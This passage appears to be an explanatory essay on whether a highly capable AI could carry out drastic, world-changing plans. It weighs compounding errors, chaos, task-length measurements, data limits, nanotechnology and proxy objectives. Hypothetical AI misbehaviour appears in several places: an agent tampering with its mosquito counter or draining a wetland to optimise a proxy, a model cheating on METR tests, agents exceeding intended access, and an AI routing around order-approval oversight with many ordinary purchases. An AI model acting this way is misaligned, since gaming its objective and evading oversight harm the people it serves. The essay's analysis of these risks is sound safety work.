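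The proof is simplest for the task of judging whether a program will stop. Suppose system A always either gives a verdict or declines, and someone writes a program G that runs A on G's own code. If A's verdict is that G will stop, G runs forever; otherwise, G stops at once. An accurate A can therefore never give the verdict that G will stop, which means that G does stop. Anyone who assumes A is accurate can prove this in a few lines, so a person can solve a problem that A cannot.

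This theorem places almost no limit on dangerous planning. It doesn't apply to a system that gives one wrong answer in a thousand, because that system isn't accurate in the required sense, but the system could still plan very well. A system could also fail on one specially built problem and still solve every problem anyone cares about. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a system might have all three properties under looser definitions that are still useful in practice. They prove a similar limit for systems that answer with calibrated probabilities, but that result also depends on specially constructed cases.

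### Errors over many steps

A system also has to carry out the plan, and each step can fail. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any failure ruins the plan, then a plan with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, a 100-step plan succeeds about 37% of the time and a 1,000-step plan about 0.004% of the time. To have an even chance of completing 1,000 steps, the system would need about 99.93% reliability per step.

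These figures assume that the system never corrects a mistake. Suppose instead that it checks each step and repeats the step whenever the check finds a failure. If the check catches a share c of failures, never rejects a correct result, and a failed attempt does no damage, the chance that a step ends correctly is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

For a plan of 1,000 steps at 99% reliability per attempt, the checks make an enormous difference:

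| Checking and retrying | Chance that the whole plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.004% |
| Checks catch 90% of failures | 36% |
| Checks catch 99% of failures | 90% |
| Checks catch every failure | Almost certain |
| Checks catch every failure, but 100 of the steps allow only one attempt | 37% |

With perfect checks, the system makes about 1,010 attempts at individual steps. If it could detect failure only at the end and had to start over, it would need about 23,000 attempts at the whole plan on average. Replanning also helps, because a system that can't complete one step may find another route. If four unrelated routes each had a 37% chance of working, at least one would work 84% of the time.

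The bottom row of the table matters most for drastic plans. Nobody can recall an organism after releasing it, or repeat an experiment that used up the only sample. Opposition also makes steps harder to retry. For example, the owners of a network may notice a failed break-in and strengthen their defenses. A plan that people would try to stop therefore probably contains more steps that allow only one attempt than an equally long plan that nobody opposes.

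Retrying also does little good if a system makes the same mistake each time. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work autonomously, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts of the same kind could help on the tasks with mixed results, but would probably do little for those it always failed.

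In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues that some errors come from the models' design. Today's language models are transformers, neural networks that pass information through a fixed stack of layers. Guo claims to prove that the number and width of these layers set a maximum depth of reasoning, beyond which accuracy falls faster than exponentially. Guo also claims to prove that training cannot change this limit, and puts it at 19 to 31 steps across 12 transformer designs. Further training on worked examples of optimal length recovered less than four percentage points of accuracy.

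If the proof holds, there is a limit to what a transformer can work out internally. Guo reports that systems with external tools outperform the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 on a test of software work, at about a third of the cost per task. A system with tools could write down intermediate results, give exact calculations to an ordinary program, and split a plan of 1,000 steps into 50 pieces of 20. It would still have to choose the pieces well. The thesis is therefore better evidence about models working alone than about agents that can run code and keep notes. It dates from May 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check its proofs.

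### Chaos and control

Some plans fail because nobody can predict what an action will do. In a chaotic system, a tiny measurement error grows exponentially and soon makes a detailed forecast useless. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, argues that this limits some abilities, even for a system with unlimited computing power. Its standard example is weather. Simulations predict it fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place.

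AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* considers a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks of radius R, at least a distance L apart. If the ball's path is off by a small distance x, the ball hits the disk where the angle of the surface differs by at least x/R. Reflection doubles that difference, so by the next disk the two paths are at least 2Lx/R apart. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the error grows fivefold at each bounce. An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, more than the radius of a disk. A launcher a thousand times as precise would allow only about four more bounces before the error grew that large.

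Chaos makes one kind of plan very implausible. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a story in which an AI confined to a computer says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends in factories for deadly nanotechnology. AI Impacts argues that at some point in such a chain, chaos would make the next event unpredictable, but it concedes that few people's worries depend on this story.

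Plans can also avoid the unpredictable parts of the world. AI Impacts points out that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up a ramp that reliably returns it, so they rarely depend on the chaotic bounces. Commenters on the copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on the forum LessWrong argued that this defeats the intended lesson about skill. One quoted the writer Gwern's remark that professionals can play for days without losing a ball. The calculation limits how far anyone can forecast the path of an untouched ball, but players repeatedly redirect the ball with the flippers.

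A commenter there added that speed, good prediction and strong interventions can partly replace one another. In a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, the hot plasma would disperse within milliseconds, but fast controllers hold it in place without predicting its behavior far ahead. A pendulum will balance upside down if its pivot vibrates fast enough. Someone who needed a high pinball score could open the machine and change the number.

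*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects more broadly that if the mere presence of chaos prevented effective planning, people couldn't plan either. Anyone claiming that a more capable system would gain little would have to show that people have already found most of the useful regularities in the world, and that no plan could avoid the chaotic parts. This is a good reply to the claim that chaos makes powerful planning impossible, but it doesn't establish how many useful regularities remain to be found, which could differ greatly between fields such as chemistry and politics.

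The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue for a more modest limit. They think intelligence helps less with long-term goals, where people must rely on rules of thumb, than with short-term work that permits detailed prediction. Their evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists score higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts suggests that this may instead be because leaders also need qualities such as charisma, and because extra intelligence helps less in their jobs. It also doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because many things people do badly don't seem inherently unpredictable.

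Steering by feedback has its own drawbacks. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* noted that control over a chaotic system lasts only as long as the controller keeps intervening. AI Impacts similarly says that anyone trying to control the weather would have to adjust it every day. The system therefore needs sensors and some means of acting for as long as the plan runs, which gives people more chances to notice it and cut it off than a single well-aimed action would. Another commenter pointed out that other agents can use feedback too, and can cancel a disturbance without being especially clever.

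The economists Millner and Heyen (2021) studied this trade-off in *Prediction*, using a model of a decision maker in a changing environment. They found that short-run forecasts can partly replace long-run ones if the decision maker can keep adjusting. The American Economic Association's summary of their work contrasts this with a farmer who must choose a crop at the start of the season and can't change it if the weather turns bad. Drastic plans involve both kinds of decision. A system could adjust a factory's construction from week to week, but it would have to predict the effects of a release into the atmosphere before making it.

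### How long a task can current models complete?

METR's time horizons are the best-known measurements of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and uses the average time of those who succeed as a task's length, though it relies on expert estimates for some tasks. It then runs an AI agent on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

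In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the 50% horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. For models released in 2025, it was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The exact values are less certain than the trend. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes on METR's earlier, smaller set of tasks, and in March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

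*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, as we would expect from the arithmetic of checking and retrying. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous repairs. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many agents could solve them in parallel.

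METR also reports 80% horizons, which have grown at a similar rate but are several times shorter. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon one fifth as long, or 3 hours and 12 minutes. If the same curve held at higher reliability, its 99% horizon would be under five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But for a plan with steps that can't be retried, performance at high reliability matters much more than the 50% horizon.

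METR's current tasks are too short to measure the newest models reliably. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model completes most of the longest tasks available, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies near or beyond the end of the data, so small changes in the fitted curve can move the estimate a long way. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June, also depends on how METR counts runs in which the model cheated. The measurements therefore support a rapid rise up to about one or two working days, but they can't establish how far beyond that the most capable models have reached.

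### From software to the physical world

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests did. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though some of the data were less robust. It found similar exponential trends across areas, but the horizons differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a 16-hour horizon in software doesn't imply the same horizon in laboratory work.

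Mistakes in software are also unusually easy to find and undo. A programmer can copy the whole project before a risky change, run the tests in seconds and restore the old version if they fail. Few physical projects allow this. Concrete is hard to remove once it sets, cells take days to grow, and testing whether a crop resists disease may take a season. A system also can't always see what went wrong, and some failures become visible only many steps later, after other work depends on the faulty step.

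Time then becomes a limit. The many trials in Thompson's circuit evolution took only weeks because the chip could test a new design every few seconds. A plan of 1,000 steps that each took a day to carry out and check would take nearly three years to complete once, however quickly the system could think. Running steps in parallel would shorten this, as would simulation where people already know the rules well enough to trust it. Elsewhere the system would need to obtain equipment and permission to run experiments.

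## What knowledge, materials and access would it need?

A system that has worked out how to build a better battery still needs facts about how the candidate materials behave, equipment to make and assemble them, money and computing to keep the work going, and people who permit the work or help with it. Step 3 of the argument is that a more capable system has these things or can get them. Thinking can partly replace each of them, but it can replace some much more than others.

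### Learning without experiments

The best-known argument that a superintelligence would need very little data is a short story by Yudkowsky, *That Alien Message* (2008). People with an average IQ of 140 notice stars flickering in a pattern, at one bit per second. After about a month and a half they have 4,194,304 bits, which they recognise as a grid, and further grids follow at ten-year intervals. Physicists work out that the grids show objects moving in a five-dimensional space, and they infer much of its physics. The senders are rather slow-witted beings whose computer is running our universe, and humanity eventually escapes by tricking them. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple.

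Yudkowsky accepts that such inference has a limit. On average, one new bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so 30 bits could narrow a billion equally likely hypotheses to one. A single video frame contains far more than 30 bits, so this limit is high. But repeated bits add nothing, and a bit carries no information about a quantity it is uncorrelated with. The apple claim is also only about thinking of general relativity, not confirming it. Einstein's and Newton's predictions for an apple near the ground differ by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect.

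The humans in the story also rely on more than thought. They get internet access from the aliens, read the aliens' physics papers, send designs to alien laboratories and pay someone to mix the vials that arrive by post. They also have half a billion years to think while three days pass for the aliens, a speed advantage of about 60 billion to one.

The writer Kevin Kelly objects to stories like this in *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Collecting it takes time, and greater intelligence doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Kelly expects "not much" to happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appears. But he accepts that it would speed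 up science, so his objection is to sudden transformation and is consistent with a drastic plan that takes ten years.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, offers a way to tell which problems thinking can solve. A system with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power might deduce that a molecule like DNA is possible, but it couldn't deduce that human bodies use it, because that depends on accidents of evolution. Much of climate science, psychology and astrophysics also depends on facts that can't be deduced this way. Thinking is most productive where people already have an accurate theory that includes the relevant facts. Public-key cryptography, for example, came from reasoning about existing ideas in computing and mathematics. A system with access to the right files could also easily look up some accidental facts, such as a supplier's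 stock list or a building's floor plan.

Dominitz and Manski show exactly how much missing observations can cost. Suppose researchers want to know what share of all patients recover from an illness, but can't observe the outcome for a share u of them. If a share m of the observed patients recovered, the overall rate is

(1 − u) × m + u × (recovery rate among the unobserved patients)

The data are consistent with any unobserved rate from 0 to 1, so the overall rate lies between (1 − u)m and (1 − u)m + u, an interval of width u. If 30% of outcomes are missing (u = 0.3) and 60% of the observed patients recovered (m = 0.6), the overall rate is between 42% and 72%.

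A study a thousand times as large would produce the same interval if 30% of its outcomes were also missing, and a faster computer would not narrow it. Recent American election polls often get answers from fewer than 2% of the people they contact, so without assumptions about the rest, the interval would cover more than 98 percentage points. Assumptions can narrow these intervals a great deal. In the patient study, if the unobserved patients recovered at a rate within ten points of the observed ones, the overall rate would be between 57% and 63%. But the data can't show whether that assumption is true.

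A different kind of data helps, such as tax records for people who won't report their income in a survey. A more capable system might be better at finding such records, or at noticing that combining two existing datasets would answer a question. It may also be able to act without a precise answer. If a treatment is worth giving whenever more than 40% of patients recover, knowing that the recovery rate is between 42% and 72% is enough to decide.

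Some outcomes are missing from records because nobody could have observed them, such as how a patient who took one drug would have done on another. Researchers deal with this by assigning the drugs at random, so they can reasonably assume that the groups are otherwise alike. A system that can run such a trial can therefore learn things that an equally intelligent system limited to reading records cannot.

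### Returns to intelligence

An air force with many pilots and few planes gains little from hiring another pilot. Economists would say that the marginal return to pilots, meaning the benefit of adding one more while everything else stays the same, is low. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes treating intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task and over what period. He lists five things that can hold a very intelligent system back:

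| Limit | Example | What intelligence might do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a certain time | Find laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them | Help to build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | The motion of three bodies under gravity is chaotic | Predict only slightly further ahead |
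| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials have legal requirements, and people are slow to change their habits | Improve the trial system or make trials less necessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Amodei expects these limits to constrain AI heavily at first and less later, as it finds ways around most of them. Suppose a project takes two years of thinking and eight years of waiting for experiments. If the thinking becomes 100 times as fast, the project still takes just over eight years, and thinking even faster could save only about another week. But if better thinking also means that the project needs only a quarter as many experiments, it takes about two years. Kelly's argument is therefore strong against the claim that faster thinking alone would greatly shorten such projects, but much weaker against the claim that choosing experiments better would.

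Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress, and that the rate could rise at least tenfold with more talented researchers. A small number of scientists make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries could also have come much earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. This is reasonable evidence that people overlook good ideas, but weaker evidence for a tenfold increase, because a list of successes leaves out the ideas that failed for lack of data. Amodei describes his essay as educated guesswork.

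Amodei's fourth limit may be weakest in the cases that worry people most. He assumes that an AI with good values would obey the law and avoid harming anyone, but a system without those values could skip clinical trials.

### Molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing is the standard test of how far design could replace industry. In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random in a liquid or gas until they react. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines called assemblers, which would hold reactive molecules in place so that they bond exactly where the design requires. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine that could result, perhaps small enough for a desktop, which would turn simple hydrocarbons such as propane into large products with every atom in place. The machine would also need electricity and cooling.

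Such a factory could build copies of itself, which is why it features in stories about AI. A system would need outside help only to make the first factory, but it would still need raw materials and energy for the rest. If the number of factories doubled every day, one would become about a billion after 30 days. If each drew one kilowatt, together they would use more than a quarter of the electricity the world now generates.

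Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers are physically impossible. Putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", he wrote, in a passage reproduced by the Foresight Institute, which is sympathetic to Drexler. C&EN's *Drexler Smalley Debate*, a 2003 exchange in a chemistry magazine, calls his two main objections the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems. The first is that an assembler's manipulators would themselves be made of atoms, so there wouldn't be room for all of them around a reaction. The second is that an atom would bond to the manipulator, which then couldn't release it in the right place.

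In an open letter on the Foresight Institute's website, Drexler replied that his assemblers have no such fingers and don't need them. Enzymes and ribosomes, which make proteins in cells, already position reactive molecules without fingers. But the comparison also helps his critics. According to a passage quoted in *grey goo is unlikely*, controlling atoms in this way takes "something very much like an enzyme". Enzymes prove that molecular machines can exist, but they mostly work in water on the materials of living things, so they are much weaker evidence that a machine could build diamond from propane.

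According to The New Atlantis (2004), nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version since he set it out in detail. But a design can survive its critics and still be very hard to build. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, by the physicist who writes as titotal (2023), describes the Nanofactory Collaboration's plan to make working prototypes, assemble complex structures, run many assemblies in parallel, and then build a nanofactory. The group hoped to complete the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. It listed about a dozen peer-reviewed articles, plus book chapters and patent applications, and as far as titotal could tell, all of them were theoretical or computational. High-quality simulations of the chemistry can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer, so an AI couldn't quickly test large numbers of designs that way.

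The collaboration also had less money than it wanted, so its slow progress is only modest evidence that the problem is hard. Some readers replied that a patient AI could wait weeks for a simulation. Others said that the diamond machinery was only an illustration, and that highly engineered bacteria could do similar damage. That may be true, but the illustration's supporters chose it because they thought it was feasible. If it isn't, people should be at least slightly less confident in the general claim. For step 3, molecular manufacturing may be possible, but nobody has shown that it can be reached.

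How much material a drastic plan needs depends partly on whether other processes that spread by themselves are physically possible. Nielsen uses the term "recipe for ruin" for instructions for mass destruction that are cheap and easy to follow. His example is Ice-9, a fictional form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that is solid at room temperature and turns any liquid water it touches into more of itself. One seed crystal would freeze the oceans. Nielsen argues that the absence of such a crystal in nature doesn't show that it is impossible, because a fairly simple structure could be too improbable to form by chance and still be possible to design. Something slightly similar happened about 2.4 billion years ago, when cyanobacteria began releasing oxygen and probably poisoned many other organisms. That process was very slow, and Nielsen doesn't claim to know that a fast one exists.

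### AI help for laboratory novices

A sound design also needs someone who can carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models could give beginners that ability. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people).

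Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts without guidance from staff. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus together model the main steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

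Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed those three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes in either group, the trial couldn't reliably detect a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the 6.6% rate they found in the internet group, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

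Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, though the difference just missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people in the AI group than in the internet group reached the step. In an analysis added afterwards, they combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit therefore looks unlikely, and the models may not have helped at all.

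The models often gave the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to show than to describe.

Participants used the leading models of mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the safety classifiers that would normally block some answers. GPT-5 became available only on day 28. These models are all now more than a year old, so the trial can't show how much current ones would help. It is also weak evidence about an AI that directs experienced technicians or laboratory robots, since neither would need to learn the basics. But the participants were given a working laboratory, whereas a real project would first have to obtain one.

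### Money and computing

Most of the missing items can be bought, so it matters how much money a system could get and how much that money could do. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the philosopher Vinding argues that if a million times as many agents were suddenly writing better software, shortages of hardware and energy would soon hold them back. In another of Vinding's examples, everyone wakes up with an IQ of 200, but their cars are no faster and their power stations produce no more energy. Vinding notes that many machines already run at 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so even a perfect redesign could make them only 2.5 to about 7 times as efficient. Any growth beyond that would take more machines, which existing machines would have to build.

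Vinding borrows the software engineer Ramez Naam's example of Intel, which has long improved itself by using its own chips to design better ones, yet has seen its growth slow. This is a fair reason for caution about forecasts of runaway economic growth. But a drastic plan needs only enough money and equipment to carry it out, which could be a tiny share of what already exists.

If 1,000 copies of a model worked around the clock and clients paid $20 an hour for each, they would bring in about $175 million a year. The profit could be far smaller, because computing costs money and competition between AI companies would push the price down towards that cost. The money would go to the company that runs the model, so the system would need an account that it controls, or people willing to spend money on its behalf.

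### The comparison with other species

The main reply to all these limits is that humans once faced them too. Our distant ancestors had no laboratories, factories or money. Humans got these largely by thinking. They worked out how to make tools, grow food, smelt metal, trade and organise themselves, and each advance gave them the means for the next. An AI would have a much easier start. Its owners might give it computers, a budget and laboratory equipment because it uses them productively. It might earn more money by selling its services. It might persuade people to do what it couldn't do itself, as the humans in Yudkowsky's story do when they give a stranger a plausible reason to mix the vials. If so, a shortage of resources would delay a capable system but not stop it.

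AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* describes a closely related argument, which it calls the second species argument. The argument is that humans control the world, and have driven other species extinct, mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities, so they would lose control if another "species" had better ones. Its final premise is that AI will become that species.

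AI Impacts lists two objections. The first is that insects live almost everywhere without being very intelligent, but being widespread doesn't give them control over, for example, whether a forest becomes farmland. The second, more serious objection is that "cognitive abilities" covers a great many things, and not all of them bring control. A calculator is better at sums than any human but has no power over people. Anyone making the argument therefore needs to identify which abilities gave humans control before claiming that AI will surpass people in them.

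Human history suggests that individual intelligence isn't enough to transform the world. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before farming began about 12,000 years ago. Much of what changed later was how much knowledge each generation inherited and how many people added to it. Someone who grew up alone in a forest would never invent metallurgy, however intelligent they were. Vinding similarly argues that people's ability to achieve goals depends heavily on culture and technology, not just on their own thinking. An AI slightly smarter than any person might therefore achieve little more than a very clever person could, if it worked alone.

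But an AI could have the advantages of culture and numbers too. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. If those copies could share what they learned, they might build up knowledge much faster than human generations did. So the role of culture and numbers weakens the original analogy, but it doesn't make AI look much less powerful.

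A bigger difference is that people own the data centres that AI runs on, whereas chimpanzees didn't build the first humans, supply their food or have any way to switch them off. People also have the same library of human knowledge as an AI, along with AI tools of their own. Early humans mostly took land and animals from species that could not organise against them, but an AI would have to take control from people who can, unless they hand it over.

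### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power to change its surroundings. An AI could become much more capable while its owners kept that power roughly constant. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise treat capability, autonomy and access as separate conditions for a catastrophe that an AI causes by itself, and add that even all three together would not guarantee one.

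The distinction doesn't show that power will stay constant. Another argument on AI Impacts' list is that people will hand most decisions to AI systems because those systems will make them better. The systems would then gain power through their capability, without any theft or deception. AI Impacts offers the objection that people don't generally seem to lose power by owning software that far outperforms them. For example, a navigation app chooses routes for millions of drivers, but any of them can ignore it because they can see the road and easily change course. The example is less reassuring for a system that manages payments or industrial equipment faster than anyone could check.

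How much power AI has in practice therefore depends on what its owners connect it to. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes internet access, control of a mouse and keyboard, and the ability to order materials, direct experiments and give instructions to people. Today's agents have some of this access, and companies commonly let coding agents run programs and edit files. In Anthropic's ART search, people did the laboratory work, so each idea went through a person before it was physically tested. One project can't show how much access companies generally give their agents. Agents have also sometimes gone beyond the access their operators intended.

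Even limited access can go a long way, because a system can use one resource to get another. With money it can buy equipment, and with equipment it can collect new facts. An agent that has a budget and can place orders may therefore not need separate permission to run an experiment, if a commercial laboratory will do it for a fee. Its owners could require a person to approve every order, but that person would have to understand what each order was for, which is much harder with 50 ordinary purchases from different suppliers than with one strange purchase.

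## Why would a wider choice lead to a more extreme action?

Giving a system more plans to choose from can't lower the best score available on its own objective, because its previous choice is still available. The system switches only if a new plan scores higher. But the higher-scoring plan may be worse for people. That is why step 4 of the argument matters, in which the objective ranks a new option above the familiar ones.

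Arbital states the problem as an inequality. In simpler notation, let U(a) be the value of plan a according to the system's objective. Let V(a) be its value to people, where zero is what they would have if nobody ran the system. Let a₁ be the plan with the highest U in a narrow option set, and a₂ the plan with the highest U in a wider set that includes the narrow one. Then it is always true that

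U(a₂) ≥ U(a₁)

and "more possibilities, more problems" is the case in which

V(a₁) > 0 but V(a₂) < 0

Arbital's full version uses expected values, based on the system's own beliefs. A system that picks a₂ may therefore know that people will hate the result. The inequality defines this kind of failure but doesn't show how often it happens.

The smile-maximising system in Arbital's fable fits this pattern. At first, its best plan is to please people with its work. Once it is capable enough, it can produce more smiles by stretching people's mouths with steel fingers or turning all the matter within reach into tiny molecular smiley faces.

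### An agent that reduces mosquitoes

Suppose an automatic counter in a town's traps records 1,000 mosquitoes a night, and the town tells an agent to make this number as low as possible. The agent can think of four plans, and a more capable version thinks of four more. The table gives invented figures for one year, with money in thousands of dollars. The town gains $1,000 for each real mosquito that a plan removes from the nightly catch, and loses the plan's cost and the harm from its side effects. The agent's objective includes only the count.

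| Plan | Nightly count | Harm from side effects | Cost | Net value to the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send leaflets about standing water | 900 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Put fish in garden ponds | 700 | 20 | 30 | 250 |
| Treat standing water with larvicide | 400 | 20 | 100 | 480 |
| Fog the streets with insecticide | 500 | 150 | 80 | 270 |
| New: release sterile males | 200 | 0 | 250 | 550 |
| New: spray the whole district from aircraft | 100 | 1,500 | 300 | −900 |
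| New: drain the wetland outside the town | 50 | 3,000 | 900 | −2,950 |
| New: tamper with the counter | 0 (really 1,000) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

With four plans to choose from, the agent picks larvicide, which is also the best of the four for the town. With eight, the new options include tampering with the counter and two drastic actions. The agent chooses to tamper, which costs almost nothing and does nothing for the town. If engineers make the counter tamper-proof, the agent takes one of the drastic actions and drains the wetland.

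The new plans also include the best one for the town. An agent whose objective was the town's net value would release sterile males, and the town would be $70,000 better off than with larvicide. So a wider choice isn't harmful by itself, but it becomes harmful when the objective leaves out something that matters and the new plans differ greatly in that respect.

The town could respond by banning each bad plan as it appears. After it secures the counter and bans draining, the agent sprays from aircraft. After it bans aerial spraying too, the agent releases sterile males and everyone is happy. But three fixes are enough only because the list has eight plans. An agent that could consider thousands might divert the stream that feeds the wetland, which would dry it out without breaking the ban on draining. Arbital predicts that when developers block the bad plans they noticed in a narrow set,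 a system with a wider set will tend to find close substitutes.

### Goodhart's law and the optimiser's curse

The mosquito count is a proxy objective. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general warning about such objectives. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024, *Catastrophic Goodhart*).

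One of the several effects the law covers, the optimiser's curse, requires only random error. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) works through an example from a 2006 paper by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler. Someone must choose among three options, each worth zero. The estimates of their values are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks the best-looking option will on average expect 0.85 but get zero. With four options the average disappointment is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54.

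Such a chooser can't expect the chosen option to turn out better than estimated. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as high as the best option's error. The best option's error averages zero, because nobody selected that option for its estimate, so the chosen option's error must average zero or more.

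Identical options are the worst case. In *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007), Smith and Winkler give revised figures for three options whose true values are one unit apart. The average disappointment falls to 0.54, and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. When the values are three units apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. Errors that all the options share also matter less. A counter that always reads 50 too high makes every mosquito plan look worse by the same amount, so it doesn't change which plan the agent picks.

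In a more realistic case, the options differ in true value and the chooser sees only a noisy score. Suppose that each option's true value V and error X are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chooser sees only the sum U = V + X and picks the highest. Since V and X vary equally, half of any high score is true value on average. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected maximum of n standard normal draws:

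(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

Dividing the result by √2 gives the expected true value of the chosen option, and multiplying it by √2 gives the expected score.

| Number of options | Score of the chosen option | Its true value | True value of the best option available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The disappointment grows from 1.1 to 3.4 as the choice widens, but the true value grows too. People with a million options are much better off than people with ten, though they get only half the value the score predicted. Even if the errors were three times as large, their expected true value would be about 1.5.

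The chosen option is also less likely to be the best one as the number of options grows. The score and the true value in this example have a correlation of about 0.71. According to Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a correlation of about 0.70 gives an even chance that the same option comes first on both measures when there are six options. With 100 options, an even chance requires a correlation of 0.91. Gwern warns against concluding that the first measure is useless, because the chosen option's average value on the second keeps rising. Arguments about AI sometimes make this mistake when they conclude that the best outcome under an imperfect objective is bad because it differs from the best outcome under human values.

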